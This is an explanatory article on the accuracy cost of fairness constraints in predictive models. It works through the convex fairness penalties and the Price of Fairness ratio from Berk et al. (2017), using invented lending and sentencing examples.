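# The cost of fairness: what a fixed loss of accuracy buys in reduced bias, and the convex framework of Berk et al. (2017)

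## What does it mean to trade accuracy for fairness?

Banks, employers and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses known facts about a person to estimate something unknown. The rule that predicts best often treats two groups of people differently, such as men and women or two races. Its owner can usually narrow the difference by accepting somewhat worse predictions. In June 2017, eight researchers at the University of Pennsylvania proposed a general way to work out how much worse the predictions would be. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk et al., 2017) defines a family of penalties for unequal treatment and a ratio, the Price of Fairness, that measures how much accuracy is lost by reducing that unequal treatment.

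### From a score to a decision

A lender might know each past borrower's income, debts and payment record, and whether they repaid. It uses this data to fit a model that gives each new applicant a score, the estimated probability of repayment. Fitting the model means searching for the settings that minimize the training loss, which measures how far the scores are from the actual outcomes.

Two losses matter here, mean squared error and log loss. Mean squared error averages the squared distance between score and outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0. A borrower with a score of 0.8 has a squared error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if they repay and 0.8² = 0.64 if they default. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is 0.22 if the same borrower repays and 1.61 if they default. The two losses differ most on confident mistakes,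 because squared error can never exceed 1 per person and log loss has no upper limit. A default at a score of 0.99 has a squared error of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6.

The lender turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and approving everyone above it. Classification accuracy is the share of these decisions that turn out right. The best threshold depends on the lender's goal. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, describes a hypothetical bank that makes $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If each score p is an accurate probability of repayment, the bank makes the most correct decisions with a threshold of 0.5 and the most money with a threshold of 0.7, where the expected gain, 300p, equals the expected loss, 700(1 − p).

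Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a repayer's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the squared error quadruples, but the applicant still gets the loan under either threshold. So "5% less accurate" might mean 5% more squared error or five more wrong decisions in every hundred, which are very different sacrifices. Berk and colleagues report the sacrifice as a relative increase in mean squared error.

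The unconstrained model, which minimises loss without regard to fairness, is the baseline for measuring every cost and gain. It can treat groups unequally even if nobody intends harm. Kearns and Roth point out in *Ethical Algorithm Design* that a minority contributes less to average error because it is smaller, so a model that cannot fit both groups well will fit the majority. Hiding group membership from the model may make this worse, since it forces one rule onto two populations. The records can be skewed too. For example, an arrest is only a proxy for a crime, and police do not watch every neighbourhood equally.

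### Which kind of fairness?

Definitions of fairness fall into two broad families. Individual fairness, as defined in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), requires that similar people get similar treatment. Someone first assigns each pair of applicants a distance from 0 to 1 that expresses how different they are for the purpose at hand. The lender's decisions may be partly random, but two applicants' chances of approval must differ by no more than the distance between them. If they are 0.05 apart, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the distances is among the hardest parts of the scheme, and they imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing them.

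Group fairness is a weaker requirement, and it guarantees correspondingly little to any one person. It compares rates or averages across groups, which any organisation with the right records can compute. As an example, an invented lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| Group (invented figures) | Would repay | Approved among them | Would default | Approved among them | Approved overall |
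|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 595 (85%) | 300 | 105 (35%) | 70% |
| B | 500 | 405 (81%) | 500 | 95 (19%) | 50% |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates for the two groups. This lender misses it by 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points, a figure known here as the decision gap. Equal opportunity, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, looks only at people who would repay and requires equal approval rates among them. The lender misses that by 85 − 81 = 4 points. Equalised odds, from the same paper, makes the same demand of defaulters as well. The gap among defaulters is 16 points, and if the larger of the two gaps serves as the single number, the lender's score on equalised odds is 16. So one model, with one set of applicants, is 20, 4 or 16 points away from fair. (A real lender would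 struggle even to fill in the table, because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.)

Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Their own criteria avoid the second problem, but they acknowledge that no measure computed only from scores, outcomes and group labels can distinguish between some cases that most people would judge differently. To show this, they construct two cases with identical statistics. In one, the best score uses group membership or a proxy for it, while in the other it uses only something directly relevant to repayment, such as income.

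The criteria generally conflict. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, a model that satisfies equalised odds must approve the two groups at different overall rates, unless it approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make it useless. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* explains a related theorem about the average scores of repayers and of defaulters. If prediction is imperfect, repayment rates differ between groups, and scores are accurate probabilities within each group, at least one of these averages must differ between the groups.

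The choice of criterion therefore has to come before any discussion of cost, and it can outweigh every other factor. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, and calculated the profits of a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%. The loss from imposing fairness on the same lender and scores therefore ranged from about 7% to 30%, depending on the definition used. Equalised odds was expensive because it holds every group to the accuracy that the score achieves for the group it predicts worst. The exercise measures profit rather than accuracy, and it assumes the lender is free to set a separate threshold for each race.

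### The trade-off curve

Once the lender has chosen a measure, it can fit many models, some weighted towards accuracy and others towards equality, and keep those that no other model beats on both. These models make up the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto or efficient frontier. Suppose the lender above uses the decision gap and finds four such models.

| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy | Decision gap | Extra wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants |
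|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 80% | 20 points | 0 |
| Mild | 79% | 12 points | 10 |
| Moderate | 78% | 8 points | 20 |
| Strict | 74% | 0 points | 60 |

A fifth model with 77% accuracy and a 12-point gap would not belong in the table, since the mild model has the same gap and makes fewer mistakes.

A lender can read the table in two ways. If its board insists on a gap of no more than 8 points, it can use the third column to find the moderate model, which is two points less accurate and so makes 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. If it can accept a loss of only one point of accuracy, it can use the second column to find the mild model, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 12. The Price of Fairness corresponds to the first reading. Zafar and colleagues take the second approach, capping the loss of accuracy and reducing unfairness as far as the cap allows.

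Each point of the gap takes more mistakes to close as the gap shrinks. In this example, the first ten extra mistakes close eight points, the next ten close only four, and closing the last eight takes forty more. Saying that fairness lowers accuracy by six points would be true of the strict model but badly misleading about the mild one. The accuracy column also combines two kinds of mistake, refusing people who would have repaid and lending to people who will default, and applicants and shareholders may weigh them differently.

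The lender could easily reduce the decision gap to zero by approving all 2,000 applicants, but accuracy would then be 60%, the share who would repay. The strict model is worth having because it also has a zero gap and is 74% accurate.

### Why convexity matters

In practice analysts trace the curve by changing what the model minimises. In place of the loss alone they minimise

loss + λ × fairness penalty,

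where the fairness penalty is a number that grows as the model treats the two groups less alike, and λ, the fairness weight, sets how much that counts. With λ at zero the result is the unconstrained model. Raise λ step by step, refit each time, and the models move along the curve towards equality.

This works only if each refit finds the minimum. The computer searches by taking small steps that lower the total, and it stops when no small step lowers it further. With some functions, it can stop at a low point that is well above the lowest one. A convex function has no such points. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, in the sense that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it.

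Suppose the search has stopped at a local optimum x\*, but better settings y exist elsewhere. Because the total f is convex, moving a small fraction θ of the way from x\* towards y changes it by at most θ(f(y) − f(x\*)), which is negative because y is better. A small step therefore lowers the total, which contradicts x\* being a local optimum, so any local optimum must be a global one. The theorem, which appears in eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization*, also needs the set of permitted settings to be convex, so that the straight path from x\* to y never leaves it.

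The guarantee means that every point on the trade-off curve is the best this type of model can do on the training data at that weight, and that varying λ traces the whole curve. Without it, a reader could not tell whether a steep curve meant that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy on this data or only that the search failed to find the best model.

Classification accuracy and the decision gap are not convex. Both stay flat while the model's settings change slightly, then jump when an applicant crosses the threshold. Berk and colleagues cite a proof by Woodworth and colleagues that finding the most accurate classifier under equalised odds is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. However, mean squared error for a linear model and log loss for a logistic one are both convex, and adding a positive multiple of a convex penalty to either keeps the whole objective convex.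 Such a penalty works on scores, though, while the lender's applicants care about decisions.

Convexity also doesn't guarantee a good model. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models predict poorly on some of their datasets, and a more flexible model might be both more accurate and fairer than any linear model on the curve.

### Where the 2017 paper came from

Minimising a loss subject to a fairness rule was already several years old as an idea by 2017. Dwork and colleagues had framed individual fairness this way in 2011, and Kamishima and colleagues had added a fairness penalty to a training objective at about the same time. The approach spread quickly between 2015 and 2017. Zafar and colleagues trained classifiers under fairness constraints, Hardt and colleagues minimised loss under equalised odds by adjusting a finished model's outputs, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined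 the cost of such constraints using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Nearly all of this work concerned yes-or-no classification. Berk and colleagues turned to regression, where predictions are continuous, and studied the trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness itself across six datasets.

The convex framework paper is easy to confuse with another paper from the same year, because both shorten to "Berk et al. (2017)". *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, March 2017) surveys competing definitions of fairness for criminologists. It shares five of the convex framework paper's eight authors but does not include the Price of Fairness. One of its examples has 1,000 imaginary women on parole, half of whom fail, and an algorithm that errs on 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. The example for men doubles the number of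 failures and keeps both error rates at 40%. The share of "will fail" predictions that prove wrong is then 40% for women and 25% for men.

Two points in the survey bear on the regression paper. Berk and colleagues insist that any trade between accuracy and fairness be quantified before anyone accepts it, and they ask how many more armed robberies would go unanticipated for a given reduction in disparity. They also note that an objective like Kamishima's is typically not convex, so a search can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. The June paper addressed both points by measuring the trade-off as a curve and using penalties that are convex by design.

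Berk and colleagues may have borrowed their paper's best-known phrase, "the price of fairness." Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis had used it as the title of a 2011 paper on resource allocation in *Operations Research*. In research on fair division, the price is usually the largest possible total benefit divided by the total benefit under a fair division. Imagine 100 people sharing an estate that each of them values at 100. Ninety value every acre equally, and each of the other ten values only a separate tenth of the land. Giving those ten the tenths they value yields a total of 1,000. Giving everyone an equal area, with the ten receiving theirs where they want it, yields 190, so the price is about 5.3. Berk and colleagues use prediction loss instead of benefit. Because a lower loss is better, they invert the ratio, dividing the fair model's loss by the lowest achievable loss. In both fields,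 a price of 1 means that the fair option does as well as the best one.

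## How do Berk and coauthors measure unfairness?

The Price of Fairness is a ratio of two models' prediction losses, and choosing those models requires a measure of unfairness. Berk and colleagues define three, called individual, group and hybrid fairness. Each is a penalty computed by comparing people in pairs, one from each group. If a woman and a man both repaid their loans and the lender's model scored the man higher, the gap between their scores can add to the penalty. The three penalties differ in whether a gap that favours the woman in another pair can cancel this one.

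### The objective

The models are linear. Each model takes a list of numbers x for each person, such as income and debts, multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds the results. If w is the list of coefficients, this sum is w·x. In linear regression, w·x is the prediction itself, for example a number of years in prison. In logistic regression, it is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, log-odds of 1 mean 73% and log-odds of 3 mean 95%.

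To fit a model, Berk and colleagues minimise

ℓ(w) + λ f(w) + γ‖w‖₂.

As before, ℓ is the prediction loss and λ f is the weighted fairness penalty. In the last term, ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and γ sets how heavily large coefficients are penalised. Statisticians often add a term like this to prevent overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data.

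The last term is unrelated to fairness, but it affects the trade-off curve. For each λ, Berk and colleagues tried several values of γ. They fitted the model on nine tenths of the data, computed ℓ + λf on the remaining tenth, repeated this for each tenth, and kept the γ with the lowest total. The chosen γ tended to rise with λ. The last term may therefore shrink the coefficients of two models on the same curve by different amounts.

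### Three penalties

A cross pair consists of person i from group 1 and person j from group 2, with recorded outcomes yᵢ and yⱼ. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, there are n₁n₂ such pairs. The individual penalty squares the gap in each pair, multiplies it by a weight d, and averages the results:

f₁(w) = (1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)²

The group penalty averages first and squares afterwards:

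f₂(w) = [(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)]²

The individual penalty adds up squared gaps, which are never negative, so every gap increases it. The group penalty adds the gaps before squaring, so a gap that favours group 1 can offset one that favours group 2.

The weight d makes pairs with similar outcomes count more. A lender wants people who repay to score higher than people who default, so a difference between their scores is not a sign of unfairness. For binary outcomes, d is 1 if the two outcomes are equal and 0 otherwise. For real-valued outcomes, Berk and colleagues first rescale the outcomes to have a standard deviation of 1, then set d = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). The weight is 1 for two people with the same outcome, 0.78 if their outcomes are half a standard deviation apart, 0.37 at one standard deviation and 0.02 at two.

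The hybrid penalty applies to binary outcomes and sits between the other two. It averages the gaps separately for pairs who both had the positive outcome and pairs who both had the negative one, squares each average, and adds them:

f₃(w) = (average gap among positive pairs)² + (average gap among negative pairs)²

A gap between two repayers can cancel a gap between two other repayers, but it can't cancel a gap between two defaulters. Berk and colleagues add that a user could weight the two terms differently or sort the pairs into other categories.

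Large datasets have many cross pairs. The sentencing data, with 385 people in the smaller group and 5,584 in the larger, have about 2.1 million. In their experiments, Berk and colleagues used a random sample of pairs, twice as many as there were people in the smaller group, or about 770 for the sentencing data. They found that using more pairs did little to improve the trade-off curves and could make their software unstable when they combined binary outcomes with the individual penalty.

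### A four-person example

Suppose four people all have a recorded outcome of 5, so that d is 1 for every pair. A model predicts 6 and 4 for the two people in group 1, and 4 and 6 for the two in group 2. The gaps in the four cross pairs are

6 − 4 = 2, 6 − 6 = 0, 4 − 4 = 0 and 4 − 6 = −2.

The individual penalty is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. The group penalty is ((2 + 0 + 0 − 2)/4)² = 0. Two other models for the same people help show what each penalty depends on.

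| Model (invented figures) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean squared error | Individual penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Slanted | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Uniform | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three models are wrong by 1 for every person, so they are equally accurate. The slanted model overrates everyone in group 1 and underrates everyone in group 2, which puts both penalties at their highest. The uniform model overrates everyone equally, which adds nothing to either penalty.

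The offsetting model is the odd one. Each group has one prediction of 6 and one of 4, so as groups they fare exactly alike, and yet the individual penalty is 2. The reason lies in an identity that Do, Putzel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty*, use to analyse a close relative of this penalty. An average squared gap equals the variance of the gaps plus the square of the average gap. When d is 1 for every cross pair, this works out as

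individual penalty = variance within group 1 + variance within group 2 + (gap between the group averages)².

In the example that is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and all of it comes from differences between people in the same group. The group penalty consists of the last term alone. (With weights between 0 and 1, as here, the group penalty can never exceed the individual penalty for the same model.)

Among a lender's applicants who will repay, some look much safer than others when they apply, and a useful model gives them higher scores. That spread in scores raises the individual penalty even if the two groups' scores match perfectly. A large individual penalty may therefore mean that the model treats the groups differently, or only that it gives very different scores to people with the same outcome.

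*Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) adapts the individual penalty to avoid this. The adapted penalty counts only the part of each gap that comes from the sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, so two people who share those attributes add nothing. The paper's worked example also sets d to |yᵢ − yⱼ|, which gives the most weight to pairs of people whose outcomes differ most, the reverse of what Berk and colleagues intended.

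### Why the penalties are convex

The prediction losses are already convex, so it remains to show that each penalty is convex in the coefficients w. This is easy because the weights d do not depend on w, since the recorded outcomes fix them before training, and the gap in a cross pair, w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ = w·(xᵢ − xⱼ), is linear in w.

The group penalty f₂ is convex because it is the square of a weighted average of linear functions, which is itself linear. If a is the average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) over all cross pairs, then f₂(w) = (a·w)². Along any straight line through the space of coefficients, a·w changes at a constant rate, so its square traces either an upward-opening parabola or a flat line, both of which are convex.

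**Individual penalty.** Expanding the squares gives f₁(w) = wᵀQw, where Q is the average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ. A function of this form is convex if Q is positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Here vᵀQv is the average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(v·(xᵢ − xⱼ))². Berk and colleagues require d to be nonnegative, so no term in this average is negative and f₁ is convex.

**Hybrid penalty.** This is a sum of two squares of linear functions, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

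The γ term is convex too, by the triangle inequality, so the whole objective is.

The matrix form also makes computation practical, because Q has one row and one column per feature, however many people there are, and a computer needs to build it only once. Do and colleagues built it from all the same-outcome pairs in a census dataset of 45,222 people in 7 seconds, and fitting the model took another 9. Berk and colleagues therefore sampled pairs because of a limitation in their software, not because the penalties required it.

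The proof depends on w·x being linear, which is a drawback for logistic regression because the penalties then compare log-odds instead of probabilities. A move from 50% to 73% counts about as much as a move from 95% to 98%. Do and colleagues point out that squared gaps between average predicted outcomes are not convex in general, so they too work with the linear part of the model. They prove that a small average squared gap in the linear part guarantees a small gap between average predictions. For logistic regression, the difference between two groups' average probabilities is at most a quarter of the root-mean-square gap in log-odds.

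The group penalty does not guarantee this. Suppose everyone in group 1 has log-odds of 0, while group 2 has one person at 3 for every three people at −1. The average log-odds are 0 in both groups, but the average probability is 50% in group 1 and 44% in group 2.

### One model or two

The analyst needs each person's group membership to compute the penalties during training, but the model may not need it to produce a score. In what Berk and colleagues call the single-model setting, one set of coefficients applies to everybody and group membership is not a feature, so the lender never has to ask an applicant about it. In the separate-models setting, each group has its own coefficients, w₁ and w₂, and the lender must know an applicant's group to produce a score.

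With separate models, the gap becomes w₁·xᵢ − w₂·xⱼ, which is linear in the two sets of coefficients taken together, so the same proofs apply.

Using one model or two changes what the penalty can achieve. Most regression models include an intercept, a fixed amount added to every prediction. With a single model, the intercept cancels out of the gap between any two predictions, so the only way to reduce the penalty is to change how much the features count. With two models, the analyst can remove the group penalty entirely by raising every score in one group by the same amount, which keeps the order of applicants within each group. The individual penalty is harder to remove because scores still vary within each group.

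Separate models can also give different scores to two applicants who have identical files but belong to different groups, which a single model cannot do. If one of them later repaid and the other defaulted, perhaps through bad luck, their pair has a weight of zero, so none of the three penalties counts the difference in their scores.

### How the penalties relate to other criteria

If d is constant, the group penalty no longer depends on outcomes and becomes a multiple of the squared difference between the two groups' average predictions. This difference is the mean-score gap. Calders et al. (2013) had already studied the criterion that the averages match, called equal means, in linear regression. It is the counterpart of statistical parity for scores. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) includes a version of the penalty as a comparison method,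 using squared differences between groups' average log-odds. In a neural network the log-odds are not a linear function of the weights, so the convexity proof above does not apply to this penalty.

The hybrid penalty corresponds to a different pair of criteria. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define balance for the positive class as equal average scores, across groups, among people whose true outcome is positive. Balance for the negative class requires the same among people whose true outcome is negative. They reason that defendants who will not be arrested again have done nothing to warrant higher risk scores in one group than in the other. When a score can only be 0 or 1, its average among people with a negative outcome is the false positive rate, so the two kinds of balance together become equalised odds, as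 *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains. The hybrid penalty is zero when both kinds of balance hold, though for logistic regression it compares average log-odds, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues compare average probabilities. Giving the negative pairs no weight would leave a counterpart of equal opportunity.

With binary outcomes, the group penalty looks like statistical parity but is closer to the hybrid penalty. The invented lender from the previous section had 700 repayers and 300 defaulters in group A, and 500 of each in group B. Of its million cross pairs, 700 × 500 = 350,000 consist of two repayers and 300 × 500 = 150,000 of two defaulters. The other half have a weight of zero. If g₊ is the gap between the groups' average scores among repayers and g₋ the gap among defaulters, then

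group penalty = (0.35 g₊ + 0.15 g₋)²
hybrid penalty = g₊² + g₋².

Suppose repayers in group A score 0.03 higher than repayers in group B, while defaulters in group A score 0.07 lower than defaulters in group B. The two parts of the group penalty cancel, so it is zero, but the hybrid penalty is 0.0009 + 0.0049 = 0.0058. The penalties also run on different scales, so the same λ can have a small effect with one and a large effect with another.

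Criteria that compare people with the same outcome are hard to apply when outcomes are real-valued, because there may be no two people with exactly the same one. Berk and colleagues gradually reduce the weight on a pair of people as their outcomes move apart. Do and colleagues instead sort outcomes into bins that each contain at least one member of every group, and compare people within a bin.

All of these penalties apply to predictions, so they measure the disparity of interest directly when the prediction itself matters, as with an estimated crime rate. When a lender applies a threshold to the predictions, the penalties become convex relaxations of a rule about decisions that is hard to optimise. Decisions can satisfy such a rule even when the predictions differ between groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives an example from hiring in which a cut-off score of 5 satisfies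 both statistical parity and equal opportunity, although among unqualified applicants the women average 5.3 and the men 2.8. The penalties can also fall without changing any decisions. If the lender halves every coefficient in its model, all three penalties fall by three quarters, but applicants stay in the same order, so a lender that approves the top 60% still approves the same people.

### Is this accuracy under another name?

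If a model predicts every outcome perfectly, two people with similar outcomes receive similar predictions, so all three penalties are small. Berk and colleagues raise the objection that the penalties might therefore be just an unusual way of measuring accuracy. They reply that perfect predictors almost never exist, and that between two models of similar accuracy, the penalties are lower for the one that treats similar cross pairs more alike. The four-person example supports their reply, since its three models have the same mean squared error but individual penalties of 0, 2 and 4.

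A calculation for the real-valued case further shows how the two ideas differ. Suppose the outcomes in both groups follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a well-fitted linear model predicts them.

| Share of variation the model explains | Individual penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% (constant prediction) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.27 |
| 100% (perfect prediction) | 0.18 |

The penalty rises and then falls as the model improves, so it does not track accuracy over the whole range. The perfect predictor's penalty is above zero because people whose outcomes differ by one standard deviation still have a weight of 0.37. The two groups are identical in this calculation, so none of these figures reflects a difference between them.

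The first row of the table points to the other extreme, a model that predicts the same value for everyone. Such a model has a penalty of zero on all three measures, but it is useless. Only the prediction loss excludes it, which is why λ matters so much. Berk and colleagues report that as they raised λ, the models approached the best constant prediction on every dataset.

This has to happen for the individual penalty with real-valued outcomes, because every pair has a positive weight and so only a constant prediction brings the penalty to zero. But the group penalty is zero whenever a·w = 0, and a model with dozens of coefficients can satisfy that single equation and still give different people different predictions. The γ term may be part of the explanation, since its weight rose along with λ and it pulls every coefficient towards zero.

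### Recorded outcomes as merit

The design assumes that the recorded outcomes, y, are correct, and no choice of λ can make up for errors in them. Berk and colleagues treat y as "the ground truth description" of a person's merit for the task, and they say directly in the shorter workshop version of the paper that they define the similarity of two people by this label. Most work on individual fairness compares people's features instead. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes the usual pairwise penalty as giving more weight to people whose features are similar by a measure suited to the task. Dwork and colleagues had admitted that such a measure is hard to justify. Using outcomes avoids that difficulty, but only if the records are right.

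In the sentencing data, the outcome is the sentence a judge imposed. If judges give men six years and women four for the same crime, and sentences have a standard deviation of two years, then the sentences of a man and a woman who committed that crime are one standard deviation apart, and their pair has a weight of 0.37. A man and a woman who each received five years, for crimes of different severity, have a weight of 1. A model that copied the judges exactly would have a small penalty, but its predictions for new defendants would repeat the judges' bias.

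Another dataset comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Berk and colleagues describe the task as predicting whether someone would commit a violent crime within two years, but the data record arrests. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, note that two people with the same chance of reoffending may have different chances of arrest. A risk tool that looks fair when judged by arrests could therefore be unfair when judged by offences.

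The direction of the error is harder to determine. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that arrest records exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Fogliato and colleagues studied about 3.5 million violent crime incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For murder and rape, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar within states. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places where more of the offenders were Black.

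These findings are compatible because they mostly concern different crimes. Berk and colleagues used COMPAS labels that cover only violent crime, so the evidence from Fogliato and colleagues is more relevant to those labels. It suggests that the labels are unreliable but gives no simple rule for correcting them. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the police data they used cannot correct the problem alone.

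Lenders' records are also incomplete because they cover only approved applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a decision rule trained to reduce disparity among accepted people can mask the true disparity in the whole population.

Biased labels can even make a growing disparity look like a shrinking one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this with models that trace the outlines of objects in pictures, deliberately corrupting the labels and keeping a clean set for comparison. On a set of face photographs, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. These results are little guide to how large such errors are in lending or sentencing, where no clean set exists.

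Scutari and colleagues describe Wachter and co-authors' distinction between two kinds of fairness criteria. Criteria that compare people with the same recorded outcome are "bias-preserving", because a model that reproduces biased records perfectly can satisfy them. Criteria that ignore recorded outcomes, such as statistical parity, are "bias-transforming". With their standard weights, all three of Berk and colleagues' penalties are bias-preserving. An analyst who distrusts the records can set d to a constant and use the group penalty to pursue equal mean predictions across groups, though Hardt and colleagues' objections to statistical parity would then apply. The prediction loss would still compare every prediction with the same records, so some of the accuracy the lender appeared to give up might be accuracy at reproducing the records' errors.

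## What is the Price of Fairness, and what did six datasets show?

Berk and colleagues applied their penalties to six datasets, ranging from census records to prison sentences. For each dataset, they fitted a series of models with increasing fairness weight λ and plotted prediction loss against remaining unfairness. The Price of Fairness puts these curves on a common scale. It is simple to calculate but easy to misread, because it measures both fairness and accuracy relative to the unconstrained model.

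### From a fairness weight to a cap

An analyst sets λ, but a lender's board would probably rather cap the penalty, for example at 0.05. If the loss and the penalty are both convex, the two methods produce the same models.

Half of this is true even without convexity. Suppose a model minimises ℓ + λf and has a penalty of 0.05. No other model with a penalty of 0.05 or less can have a lower loss, because its total would be lower too. Every model in the sweep therefore has the lowest loss possible at its level of unfairness.

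Convexity is needed to show that the sweep can reach every cap. Let L(c) be the lowest loss that any model achieves with a penalty of at most c. If we average the coefficients of the best models under two different caps, the new model's loss and penalty are each no higher than the average of the original two, because ℓ and f are convex. L is therefore convex, so at any cap above zero, a straight line can touch its graph without rising above it anywhere else. If the line's slope is −λ, the best model under that cap also minimises ℓ + λf. So λ is the extra loss per unit of penalty removed at that point on the curve. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Position*.

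Without convexity, sweeping the weight can miss most of the curve. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the loss is cos x and the penalty is sin x, for angles x from 0 to 90 degrees. If the penalty is capped at 0.5, the best angle is 30 degrees, where the loss is 0.87. No weight produces that result, because any weight below 1 gives a loss of 0 and a penalty of 1, and any weight above 1 gives the reverse. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) raises the same problem for neural networks, where many fairness methods minimise a weighted sum and so can miss parts of a non-convex curve. The linear and logistic models that Berk and colleagues used do not have this problem.

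Even when the problem is convex, nobody knows in advance which λ corresponds to which cap. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search that took seven full training runs to find the weight that set half of a neural network's parameters to zero. Such searches are less of a burden for small regressions, which are quick to refit, and Berk and colleagues wanted the whole curve anyway.

### The definition

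If w\* is the unconstrained model, Berk and colleagues define the Price of Fairness as

PoF(α) = [lowest ℓ(w) among models with f(w) ≤ α f(w\*)] / ℓ(w\*).

α is the share of the original penalty that the owner still allows. A PoF of 1.05 means that the loss is 5% higher than the unconstrained model's. At α = 1 the unconstrained model is allowed, so PoF(1) = 1. Lowering α only removes models from the allowed set, so PoF can only rise or stay the same.

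For linear regression with the group penalty, a short calculation gives the whole curve, provided the γ term is left out and the loss is measured on the training data. The group penalty is the square of a weighted average gap, so keeping a share α of the penalty means keeping √α of the gap. Squared error, meanwhile, grows with the square of the distance from its minimum. The result is

PoF(α) = 1 + C(1 − √α)²,

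where C is the relative rise in loss from closing the gap completely. Suppose the unconstrained model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.40, and closing the gap raises the loss to 0.55, so that C is 0.1.

| λ (invented figures) | Remaining share α | Gap | Loss | PoF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.504 | 1.009 |
| 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.513 | 1.025 |
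| 0.68 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.523 | 1.047 |
| 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.541 | 1.081 |
| No finite value | 0 | 0 | 0.550 | 1.100 |

Halving the penalty here raises the loss by just 0.9%, but it closes only 29% of the gap. To halve the gap, the owner must cut the penalty to a quarter of its original value. The early reductions add little loss because the loss hardly changes near its minimum. Later reductions add more and more, and no finite λ removes the penalty entirely.

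The same square root appears under a stricter definition of fairness. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint*, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu define fairness as predictions having the same distribution in every group, and they cap unfairness at a fraction ε of the unconstrained model's. The best prediction for each person is then a weighted average of the unconstrained prediction, with weight √ε, and the perfectly fair one, with weight 1 − √ε.

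### A share of what?

Because α is relative, it hides how unfair the unconstrained model was. Two invented datasets show how much this can matter.

| Dataset (invented figures) | Penalty at α = 1 | Penalty at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 1 | Loss at α = 0.5 | PoF(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

PoF is much lower on dataset B, even though loss rises four times as much there for each unit of penalty removed. On B, removing 0.01 of penalty adds 0.01 of loss, while on A, removing 0.20 adds 0.05. Even after its penalty has halved, model A is ten times as unfair as model B was to begin with.

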